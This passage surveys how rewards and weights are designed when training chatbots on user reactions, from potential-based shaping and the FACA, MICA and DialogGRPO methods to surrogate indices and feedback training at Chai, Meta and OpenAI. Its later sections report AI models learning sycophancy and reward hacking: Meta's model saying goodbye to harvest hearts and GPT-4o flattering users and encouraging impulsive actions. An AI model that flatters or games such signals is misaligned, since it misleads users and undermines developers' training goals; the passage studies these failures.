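Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero whenever a conversation is over, only −Φ(s₁) remains. That number is fixed before the first reply, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the undiscounted version for agents built on language models.

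In the spreadsheet session, suppose the potentials are the value model's earlier predictions (0.50, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.80), followed by zero at the end, with no discounting. The added rewards are then +0.10, −0.25, +0.45 and −0.80. They sum to −0.50, the negative of the first prediction, because the later predictions cancel out. The −0.80 for the sign-off offsets credit already given to earlier replies. The sign-off also receives the session rating of 0.75, so its total is −0.05, which equals the change from the last prediction to the rating.

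According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no other form of reward that depends only on the step from one state to the next keeps the best policy unchanged in every environment, except a rescaling of the original reward.

FACA does not have this form. It never takes back the credit for a pleasing reply, and it trains each reply on the immediate reaction without adding later ones. Suppose that at some turn half the parallel conversations contain a refusal that company policy requires, and the other half contain a concession. The refusals lead to success 60% of the time and the concessions 40%, but every customer objects to a refusal and accepts a concession. Averaged over large groups, the advantages are

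| Reply | From the final result | From the reaction, × 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Concession | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Training would make the concession more likely even though it succeeds less often. The researchers acknowledge that FACA deliberately changes the training signal and lacks the guarantee. They limit the reaction's weight to 0.5 so that the final result contributes more overall, but the reaction can still outweigh the final result on a particular turn.

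Bonuses that recur at every turn can also favor longer episodes or delay the ending, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes. A chatbot that earned a plain +1 for every detail could ask for a name, an order number and an address in three messages instead of one. FACA's normalisation reduces this incentive because a turn earns nothing when every customer supplies a detail at that turn.

Potential-based shaping avoids these distortions but can have very little effect. If developers train each reply on the full undiscounted return, the added rewards from that reply onward sum to −Φ(s). This sum depends only on the conversation before the reply, so it can't favor one reply over another. The added rewards only matter when the training method gives more weight to what happens soon after a reply.

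With many training methods, rewards added during a conversation can help or harm learning, even if the best policy stays the same. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains that this can happen with Proximal Policy Optimization because it works with rewards for single steps, sums over short horizons and normalised values. The paper considers a navigation task in which the potential is negative until the end and then becomes zero. Every ending earns a bonus, including falling into lava, so the paper predicts more deaths early in training. A chatbot could face the same problem if its potential were minus the user's distance from a solution, because abruptly ending the conversation would earn an immediate bonus.

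### Rewarding progress towards a target

*MICA* uses a potential to train emotional-support chatbots, but makes progress the whole reward instead of adding it to a separate result. A judge model tracks three needs of a simulated user: to be understood, to be comforted and to be encouraged to act. The needs form a point (x, y, z), and the target is the origin, where all three are satisfied. The distance from the target and the reward for turn t are

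$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$$

If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3, so its reward is 2. Basing each reply's reward only on the remaining distance would be less fair, since a poor reply late in a good conversation would score better than a good reply at the start of a difficult one.

A reply may also prepare the ground for progress several turns later, so *MICA* calculates the return R from each turn onward, with a discount factor of 0.95. The advantage combines immediate and later progress:

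$$A_t = 0.5\,\frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + 0.5\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The first term compares returns at the same turn across parallel conversations, because returns depend strongly on how far a conversation has gone. The second compares immediate progress across all turns of those conversations, because immediate progress shows no such trend.

Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the user's total progress, φ₀ − φ_T. But *MICA* discounts later progress and counts immediate progress both on its own and as part of the return. A reply that helps at once therefore gets more credit than one that produces the same improvement three turns later. *MICA* takes the idea from potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem does not cover this mixture of immediate progress and return.

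The comparison with GRPO is useful because both methods received the same progress rewards. GRPO added them up and gave every reply in a conversation the same advantage. The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of long support conversations, averaged over three training runs. The "immediate progress" column shows a baseline that normalises the turn rewards across the batch and ignores later progress.

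| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate progress | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

*MICA* beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points. Rewarding immediate progress alone produced about 40% to 75% of that gain. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two other models changed the EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. However, the training environment was adapted from EMPA. On two other tests of emotional understanding, *MICA*'s lead over GRPO was only about 1 to 3 points.

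Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, also reward changes in a simulated user's state, but keep a separate final score. Their scenarios include comforting someone, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake and getting to know a stranger. After each reply, the simulator updates the user's negative emotion a and relationship with the chatbot b, both from 0 to 100. The turn reward is the average improvement:

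$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{t-1} - a_t}{100} + \frac{b_t - b_{t-1}}{100}\right)$$

The method then subtracts the conversation's own average turn reward:

$$A_t = A^{\text{final}} + 15\,(r_t - \bar r)$$

Suppose a successful conversation has an advantage of +1 and three turn rewards of 0.05, −0.07 and 0.05. The two replies above the average reward of 0.01 each get an advantage of 1.6, and the one below it gets −0.2. The turn rewards move credit between replies, but the conversation's average advantage is still 1. FACA can change that average, because a conversation with better reactions at every turn gains credit at every turn.

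Subtracting the average made a large difference. On a scale where 0 means that the user ended in the same state as at the start, Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training and +22.4 afterwards. It reached only +10.0 without this subtraction, and −4.9 without turn rewards.

The same trained model scored +16.6 with a different simulator, up from −23.7 before training, so the improvement was not limited to the first simulator. However, each simulator favored the model it was built on. People ranked 15 existing models in largely the same order as the simulators did, but the reported human comparisons do not include the newly trained models.

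Keeping the average unchanged does not provide the guarantee that potential-based shaping does. An honest refusal may briefly upset the user but make a good outcome possible later. The method of Zhu and colleagues gives the refusal less credit and the later replies more, even if those replies succeeded only because of the refusal.

### When separate turn rewards do not help

In *UserRL*, Qian and colleagues found that how they scored the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit among its turns. They trained models in five environments, including travel booking, persuasion and a story puzzle, and tested them in those five and three others. Fixed rules awarded points when the model made progress on the task.

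The researchers varied both choices. They scored a conversation either by the plain sum of its turn rewards or by a discounted sum, which favors early progress. Within a conversation, they gave every turn equal credit, gave each turn its discounted return, or used a formula that raised turn rewards of 0 to 0.5 and left rewards of 1 unchanged. The table shows average scores across all eight environments:

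| Credit within the conversation | Score for the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted return | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Raised turn rewards | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Favoring early progress raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Giving turns different amounts of credit then lowered it. Using the raw turn rewards was worse still, and training collapsed.

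One reason is that these rewards were the same for good and useless questions. In a guessing game, a question that rules out half the possible answers gets a reward of 0, and so does an irrelevant question. The paper's formula subtracts the average score of whole conversations from a turn's reward to get the turn's advantage. When that average is above zero, a turn with a reward of 0 has a negative advantage, so training on raw rewards discourages useful questions as well as poor ones.

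These results are compatible with those for FACA, whose labels depend on the customer's answer, so a useful question can earn +1 before the task is complete. Turn rewards help if they contain information about the particular reply, which the fixed rules in *UserRL* often did not provide.

The researchers also replaced the simulator with people in two of the games. The 8B model's success rate in the guessing game rose from 56% to 78%. The simulator mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people volunteered hints. There were only 41 test items, but the result shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how much its conversation partner helps.

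### Giving a question credit for what it makes possible

In the spreadsheet session, the clarifying question should earn credit from the working formula it made possible.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026), calculate such credit by looking ahead. They removed some of the information from detailed requests to a commercial assistant, so they knew exactly what was missing. A simulated user had the full request and revealed a missing fact only when the model asked about it.

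Their method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations before training:

1. A stronger language model, which can see the missing facts, suggests several questions.
2. The simulated user answers each one. If the answer contains new facts, the method continues from there with further questions.
3. Paths that have uncovered the same facts merge, so the method does not have to explore the same situation twice.
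4. The method samples K paths onward from each question and scores the answers they lead to.

The reward for a question is

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_k - \lambda L_k\right) + \alpha\,\min(n,\, n_{\max})$$

F measures how well the final answer on path k covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions. L is the number of steps on that path, and λ is the penalty per step. The second term is a capped bonus for the n facts that the question reveals immediately.

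Suppose a user asks for a laptop recommendation. If the chatbot asks about budget and screen size, it learns two facts, and the average look-ahead score is 0.60. If it asks what the laptop is for, it learns one fact, but the average score is 0.80. With a bonus of 0.05 per fact, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.85, so training favors the second question. The reward for a question that reveals nothing is the average look-ahead score for that point minus λ, because the question used up a turn.

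The method normalises these rewards across the alternative questions at the same point in the conversation. This comparison is cleaner than FACA's, because conversations at the same turn in FACA may have reached different stages.

Before training, Qwen3.5-27B answered almost every vague request without asking anything. Coverage in the table is the average of F for requests with both the goal and the details obscured:

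| Method | Asks when the request is vague | Asks when it is complete | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Instruction to ask questions | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Imitating the best mapped conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

An instruction made the model ask questions more often, but it asked about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. Training taught it to distinguish between the two. Most of the improvement came from imitating good conversations, and comparing alternative questions added another 0.04 to coverage.

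The look-ahead term was necessary for that last gain. Without it, coverage fell to 0.60, below the result of imitation. The model still uncovered almost as many facts per question, but those facts contributed less to the answer. Without the immediate bonus, coverage stayed at 0.66.

Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound because the simulated user answers every matching question willingly and precisely. Real users may give partial answers, change the subject or get tired of questions. The simulated user's preferences were also fixed in advance, while a person shopping for a laptop may discover what matters only after seeing some options.

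### Learning from real users' follow-ups

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which uses messages from real users instead of a simulator's labels. GPT-4o sorted the user messages in WildChat by type. In about 27% of them, users tried again with some feedback. In 5% they repeated the request without feedback, and in only 1% they expressed praise. The rest opened conversations or made new requests. After the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

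Like *WildFeedback*, one version of RLHI pairs each criticized reply with a preferred rewrite based on the user's follow-up. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations. Unlike FACA, this method does not combine the reaction with a final result.

The users had been talking to ChatGPT. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B reconstruct the replies from the surrounding conversation. The users therefore never saw the replies labeled as rejected in the training pairs.

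For the main test, the researchers set aside conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging them as each user might. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites guided by it. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting, and 5.7 points came from the feedback. In a separate study, ten people preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

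The feedback made little difference on two standard tests of following instructions. The model's score rose from 34.7 to 35.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 50.0 to 51.2 on Arena-Hard. Feedback from WildChat users mainly improved replies to other WildChat requests.

Most of the benefit also depended on Jin and colleagues' use of reward models to remove low-quality examples and rewrites that scored worse than the original. The model gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. The unfiltered data included harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted the user's own earlier request, which a scheme like FACA would label −1.

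## How are the weights chosen?

The methods described so far use weights that their designers picked. For example, FACA adds the user's reaction at half weight, and DuCA weights turns and sessions equally. Developers can also estimate weights from data, compare several in training, or let them change during training.

### Fitting weights to satisfaction

The idea of estimating weights is older than today's chatbots. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T published *PARADISE*, a method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, such as one that gives train times. A system that confirms every detail makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, and developers had no way of telling which mattered more to users. *PARADISE* combines the two in one formula:

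$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Task success, κ, measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, corrected for chance. Each cost c is a quantity to keep low, such as the number of utterances or of repairs (utterances spent clearing up a misunderstanding). N stands for normalisation. Users rate their satisfaction after the dialogue, and linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict those ratings.

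Normalisation makes the weights directly comparable. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 users of two systems, in which task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Reducing repairs by one standard deviation therefore goes with about twice as much extra satisfaction as increasing success by one standard deviation. System A is more successful (κ averages 0.83, against 0.66 for system B) but needs 27 repairs per dialogue, compared with 10 for B. B gets the higher overall score, although with so few users the difference is not quite statistically significant.

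The regression gives the number of utterances no weight. Longer dialogues also had more repairs (the correlation is 0.91), so length added almost nothing to the prediction. This is harmless in an evaluation, but in training a model could needlessly prolong dialogues without penalty as long as it avoided repairs.

Once developers have the weights, they can score new dialogues without asking for more ratings. They can also score parts of a dialogue, if the same things predict satisfaction with the parts as with the whole. Walker and colleagues say that this assumption needs testing, and they warn against reusing weights for other systems or tasks. A review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), adds that users interpret survey questions differently and that modern chatbots are too complex for the method.

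### Fitting weights to a later outcome

Developers can replace the satisfaction rating with a later outcome, such as whether the user is still active after a month. They then weight each early signal by how well it predicts that outcome. Meta has checked how its signals correlate with retention.

Economists use a similar method to estimate the long-term effects of a policy without waiting for them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes S into a prediction of the later outcome Y:

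$$\text{index}(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

For a chatbot, the method would have three steps:

1. Developers use data on past users to learn how return visits depend on early signals.
2. They run a short experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version.
3. They compare the average index in the two groups. The difference is the estimated effect on return visits.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training program in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

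The method assumes that the new version affects the later outcome only through the early signals. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states more exactly that, among people with the same early signals and background, the later outcome must not depend on which version they received. The link between signals and outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the experiment.

Flattery can break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and half of them are contented:

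| Users | Number | Click thumbs-up | Return next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Not contented | 500 | 50 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 600 |

Suppose also that, within each group, people who click are no more likely to return than people who don't. Overall, 72% of people who click return, compared with 56% of those who don't, because most people who click are contented. Because of this correlation, a regression would give a thumbs-up a weight of 16 percentage points.

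Now a new version flatters its users. The number who click rises to 300 among the contented and 150 among the others, but nobody becomes more contented, so 600 people return as before. The index predicts 450 × 0.72 + 550 × 0.56 = 632 return visits, which is 32 too many, so training on it would reward flattery.

Refitting the weights on the new version would not reveal the problem, because people who click still return more often than people who don't (67% against 55%). The problem shows up when the two versions are compared. Under the assumption, the return rate among people who click should be the same for both, but it dropped from 72% to 67%.

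The result can be worse if flattery replaces accurate answers. If the number of contented users falls to 450 and each group clicks at the same rates as before, 580 people return, but the index predicts about 630. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, where the early signal improves while the outcome gets worse.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two conditions behind the assumption. The whole effect must pass through the early signals, and no hidden cause, such as contentment in the example, may influence both the signals and the outcome. Adding more signals makes the first condition more plausible but does not ensure the second.

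### How well do early signals work in practice?

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants expected hidden causes to distort weights fitted to ordinary usage data. For example, people with more free time both use a service more now and stay with it longer.

Changes tested on online services rarely helped in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions tended to involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.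 When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. Scoring a chatbot on messages per session could likewise reward worse replies that lead people to send more messages at first but return less often.

A weighted index can still be better than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target to increase revenue over 18 months. A rule based on a surrogate index did better than the status quo, while a rule that maximized revenue in the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement over it.

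These successes involve choosing among changes that people designed for other reasons. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it searches for whatever raises the index. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that does the same. The team notices that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60.

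The workshop participants preferred to estimate weights from past experiments, comparing each change's effect on the early signals with its effect on the later outcome. In such an experiment, the flattering chatbot would get 200 more clicks but no more return visits, which would move the weight of a thumbs-up towards zero. But this approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and few companies have that many.

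Chance can also create a false link between clicks and return visits across experiments. If one group happens to contain more contented people, it will have more clicks and more return visits, even if the two versions are identical. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment into two halves and measuring the effect on clicks in one half and on return visits in the other.

### Trying several weights

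In a weight sweep, researchers train the model several times with different weights and compare the results. *MICA*, which mixes immediate progress with progress over the rest of the conversation, includes a sweep in steps of 0.1. The weight of the second part, the turn return, ran from 0 to 1, with five trials at each setting. *MICA* did best with a weight between 0.5 and 0.7:

| Weight of the turn return | Test conversations passed, out of 30 | Standard deviation across trials | Average turns per conversation |
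|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.55 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.71 | |
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.55 | 32.3 |

The equal mix passes at most one more conversation than either extreme, which could be chance. The gain is larger in a separate comparison in the paper, with three runs per setting: 8.7 for the equal mix, compared with 6.0 for immediate progress alone and 6.7 for the return alone.

One reason to expect a benefit is that mixing averages out noise. If two normalised signals have correlation c, and the weights are α and 1 − α, the variance of the mixture is

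$$1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c)$$

The variance of the combined signal is lowest at α = 0.5, where the two signals are mixed equally. If they are uncorrelated, this mix has half the variance of either signal alone. The *MICA* paper cautions that the weight with the least variance does not necessarily produce the best model.

Increasing the weight on the return also made conversations about five turns longer. The researchers consider this desirable in emotional support, but someone who wants a spreadsheet formula would probably prefer a shorter conversation.

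*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) gives a clearer curve. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do tasks in a text-based household. Episode credit scores every step by the final result of the attempt. Step credit takes steps that different attempts made after seeing the same thing and compares the rewards that followed.

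| Weight of step credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode credit alone) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step credit alone) | 84.60% |
| Adaptive | 96.88% |
| Adaptive, weights shuffled among steps | 88.54% |

The adaptive method chooses a weight λ for each step t:

$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1)$$

Here c measures how improbable the model's own text was at that step, relative to the average for the attempt. Improbable text suggests that the model had several options, so its choice may have mattered. Shuffling the weights within each attempt lowered success to 88.54%, below every fixed mixture, so the gain depends on giving more step credit to the right steps.

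The researchers evaluated each model on 128 tasks every five updates and reported the best result, which tends to inflate the scores. The adaptive result also comes from a single training run. The differences among the three fixed mixtures are too small to mean much, but the drop of about seven points at either extreme is more convincing.

These experiments suggest that a mixture of detailed and overall credit can work better than either alone, and that the exact proportions may matter little. They are less helpful for deciding how to weigh a thumbs-up against a return visit. In the household, both kinds of credit come from the same goal, and the program can check whether the agent reached it. The weight affects how efficiently the model learns, but not what counts as success. Thumbs and return visits can reward different behavior, so changing their weights can change the goal. If developers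 compared different weights by thumbs ratings, they would tend to favor a high weight on thumbs.

Two users also seldom reach the same point in a conversation in the same words, so there are few matching steps to compare. In a sample from the household environment, by contrast, 96% of steps had at least one other step with the same observation. Improbable text is also a weaker clue in conversation, because a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

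### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight keeps rewarding a signal even after it has stopped being useful. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for adjusting the weights to prevent this. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used a separate group of text-quality measures in place of human judgment.

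When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the quality score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points they had found separately.

The most successful version of the method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while bringing each reward to its proxy point θ:

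$$\min_\pi D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i$$

Each reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above, like the Lagrange multiplier for a minimum-value constraint. Unlike that multiplier, which stops at zero, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward down towards its target.

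Moskovitz and colleagues compared the method with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. Over five training runs per method, the adjustable weights gave better quality scores, and those scores held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Finding the right targets requires some access to the judgment the rewards stand in for.

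*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. The function that kept the weights between −1 and 1 made them adjust too slowly, so the researchers clipped them at those limits instead. They also repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value.

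Adjustable weights have another weakness. The usual mathematical guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, whereas developers release a single model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* therefore uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{reward}} - \lambda\,\max(J_{\text{cost}} - b,\; 0)$$

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that maximizing one score under a constraint on another can improve both when the goals do not conflict much. The researchers maximized a safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.647. The new policy raised safety from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.89 to −0.63, meeting the minimum. However, both scores came from learned reward models, and the policy only had to choose between two existing replies to each prompt.

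Developers who use constraints may still have to choose some weights by hand. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives adjustable weights to goals with a required minimum and fixed weights to the rest. Developers can also postpone the choice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model writes its reply.

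### Who decides when the levels conflict?

Suppose one set of weights produces an average session rating of 4.4 and brings back 40% of users, while another produces 4.2 and brings back 43%. Fitting the weights to ratings would select the first set, and fitting them to return visits would select the second. Fitting to a mixture of the two requires a weight for each, so the original problem remains. If a constraint on ratings is used instead, someone still has to decide how far they may fall.

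At the platforms in Sigerson's workshop, the people who approve product changes choose the weights. They give priority to long-term business results, using estimates of those results and their own judgment of costs and benefits that the estimates leave out. Many participants distrusted complicated indices because decision-makers need to know why a score changed. Business results can differ from what users want. For example, someone who solves a problem in one session and never needs the chatbot again has been served well but counts as a lost user.

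Users also disagree with one another. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* gives the example of a short recommendation that satisfies one person and disappoints another who expected detailed steps. If half the users rate detailed replies one point higher and the other half rate them one point lower, a regression on all their ratings gives detail a weight of zero, which suits neither group.

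The choice of data also determines whose preferences count most. Short experiments can overrepresent the most active users and miss people who don't use the chatbot during the test. If developers fit the weights to sessions, a person who opens 20 sessions a week has 20 times the influence of someone who opens one. Counting each person equally could produce different weights from the same logs.

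## What happened when companies trained chatbots on user feedback?

Companies can test their choice of signals and weights on their chatbot's users. They usually run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of the chatbot and compares what each group does. Chai, Meta, OpenAI and MiniMax have described using feedback this way, but only Chai and Meta published enough numbers to check their conclusions.

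### Chai: choosing among four replies

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the behavior of Chai's users to choose replies without updating the chat model. That model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on novels. GPT-J wrote four replies to each message, a much smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. Choosing among four replies can make any particular reply at most four times as likely, so the method changes a chatbot far less than reinforcement learning can.

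The reward models learned from logs that recorded what the user did after each reply. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would leave the reply as it was instead of pressing retry. A third predicted whether both would happen, which combines the two signals in the label, so nobody had to choose a weight. Chai gave each reward model its own group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

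| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring the share to about 13%.

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention, so a company that chose by conversation length would have released the least effective one for retaining users. The combined label's 5.6-point lead in retention over the no-retry label could be chance, because each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. The retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so fewer retries cannot explain why the groups differed in retention.

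Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by about 9%. A model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have helped more than seeking the highest rating.

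Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the replies say. When Chai delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A reward model trained on such data without a record of the delay would wrongly attribute the shorter conversations to the content of the replies.

### Meta: predicting which replies earn a heart

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chat model itself on a prediction of users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of replies.

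The researchers chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after the first day of use. They compared users' feedback on the first day with whether those users stayed, adjusting for differences such as how many messages each had sent. Users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a 51.9% chance. These are correlations, and users' contentment could explain both the hearts and the staying.

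The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the heart from up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts are so rare, they increased the share of examples with hearts to 10% of the training data, or 100,000 of a million. Users also react to one reply at a time, so the data never contain a liked and a disliked reply to the same message. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public collection of paired replies, removed one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. That model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on complete pairs.

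The reward model's predictions worked well for comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in A/B tests. But within conversations, the model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a love reaction. Removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data barely helped.

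Meta therefore combined the love reward model with two others trained on feedback from trained annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks instead of adding three scores for one reply. A reply with a high love score did not also need a high helpfulness score.

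The policy was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. As at Chai, the highest-scoring of four replies won, but here the policy was then trained to produce it, and the process ran for about 10,000 steps. Small shifts could therefore add up. Meta tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
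| Change in love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The evidence that love reactions increased is much stronger at the higher weight. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1% to 19% for the middle version and 19% to 37% for the last version.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because a preference model only fixes the differences between scores and its zero point is arbitrary. The usual formula for such models turns a difference into a chance of winning:

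$$P(\text{baseline reply preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.53-1.28)}} \approx 0.56$$

By this estimate, an annotator would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from the most heavily trained version in about 56% of comparisons. At a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%.

The gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms. A 28% increase from a base rate of 0.1% means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Replies containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800 per 100,000. Even if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The A/B test counted reactions, and the researchers leave training for retention to future work.

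The policy learned to say goodbye because people often send a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one example, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another, a trained model answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on love also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

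But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a reply with "bye" earns twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

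This makes it hard to decide when training has gone too far. Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but the share of replies with "bye" had already almost tripled. They suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of combining the scores in a weighted sum.

### OpenAI: the thumbs signal in GPT-4o

Meta could measure the effect of its love reward because the three versions differed only in the weight given to that reward. OpenAI changed several things at once when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It changed how the chatbot used feedback and memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

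The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

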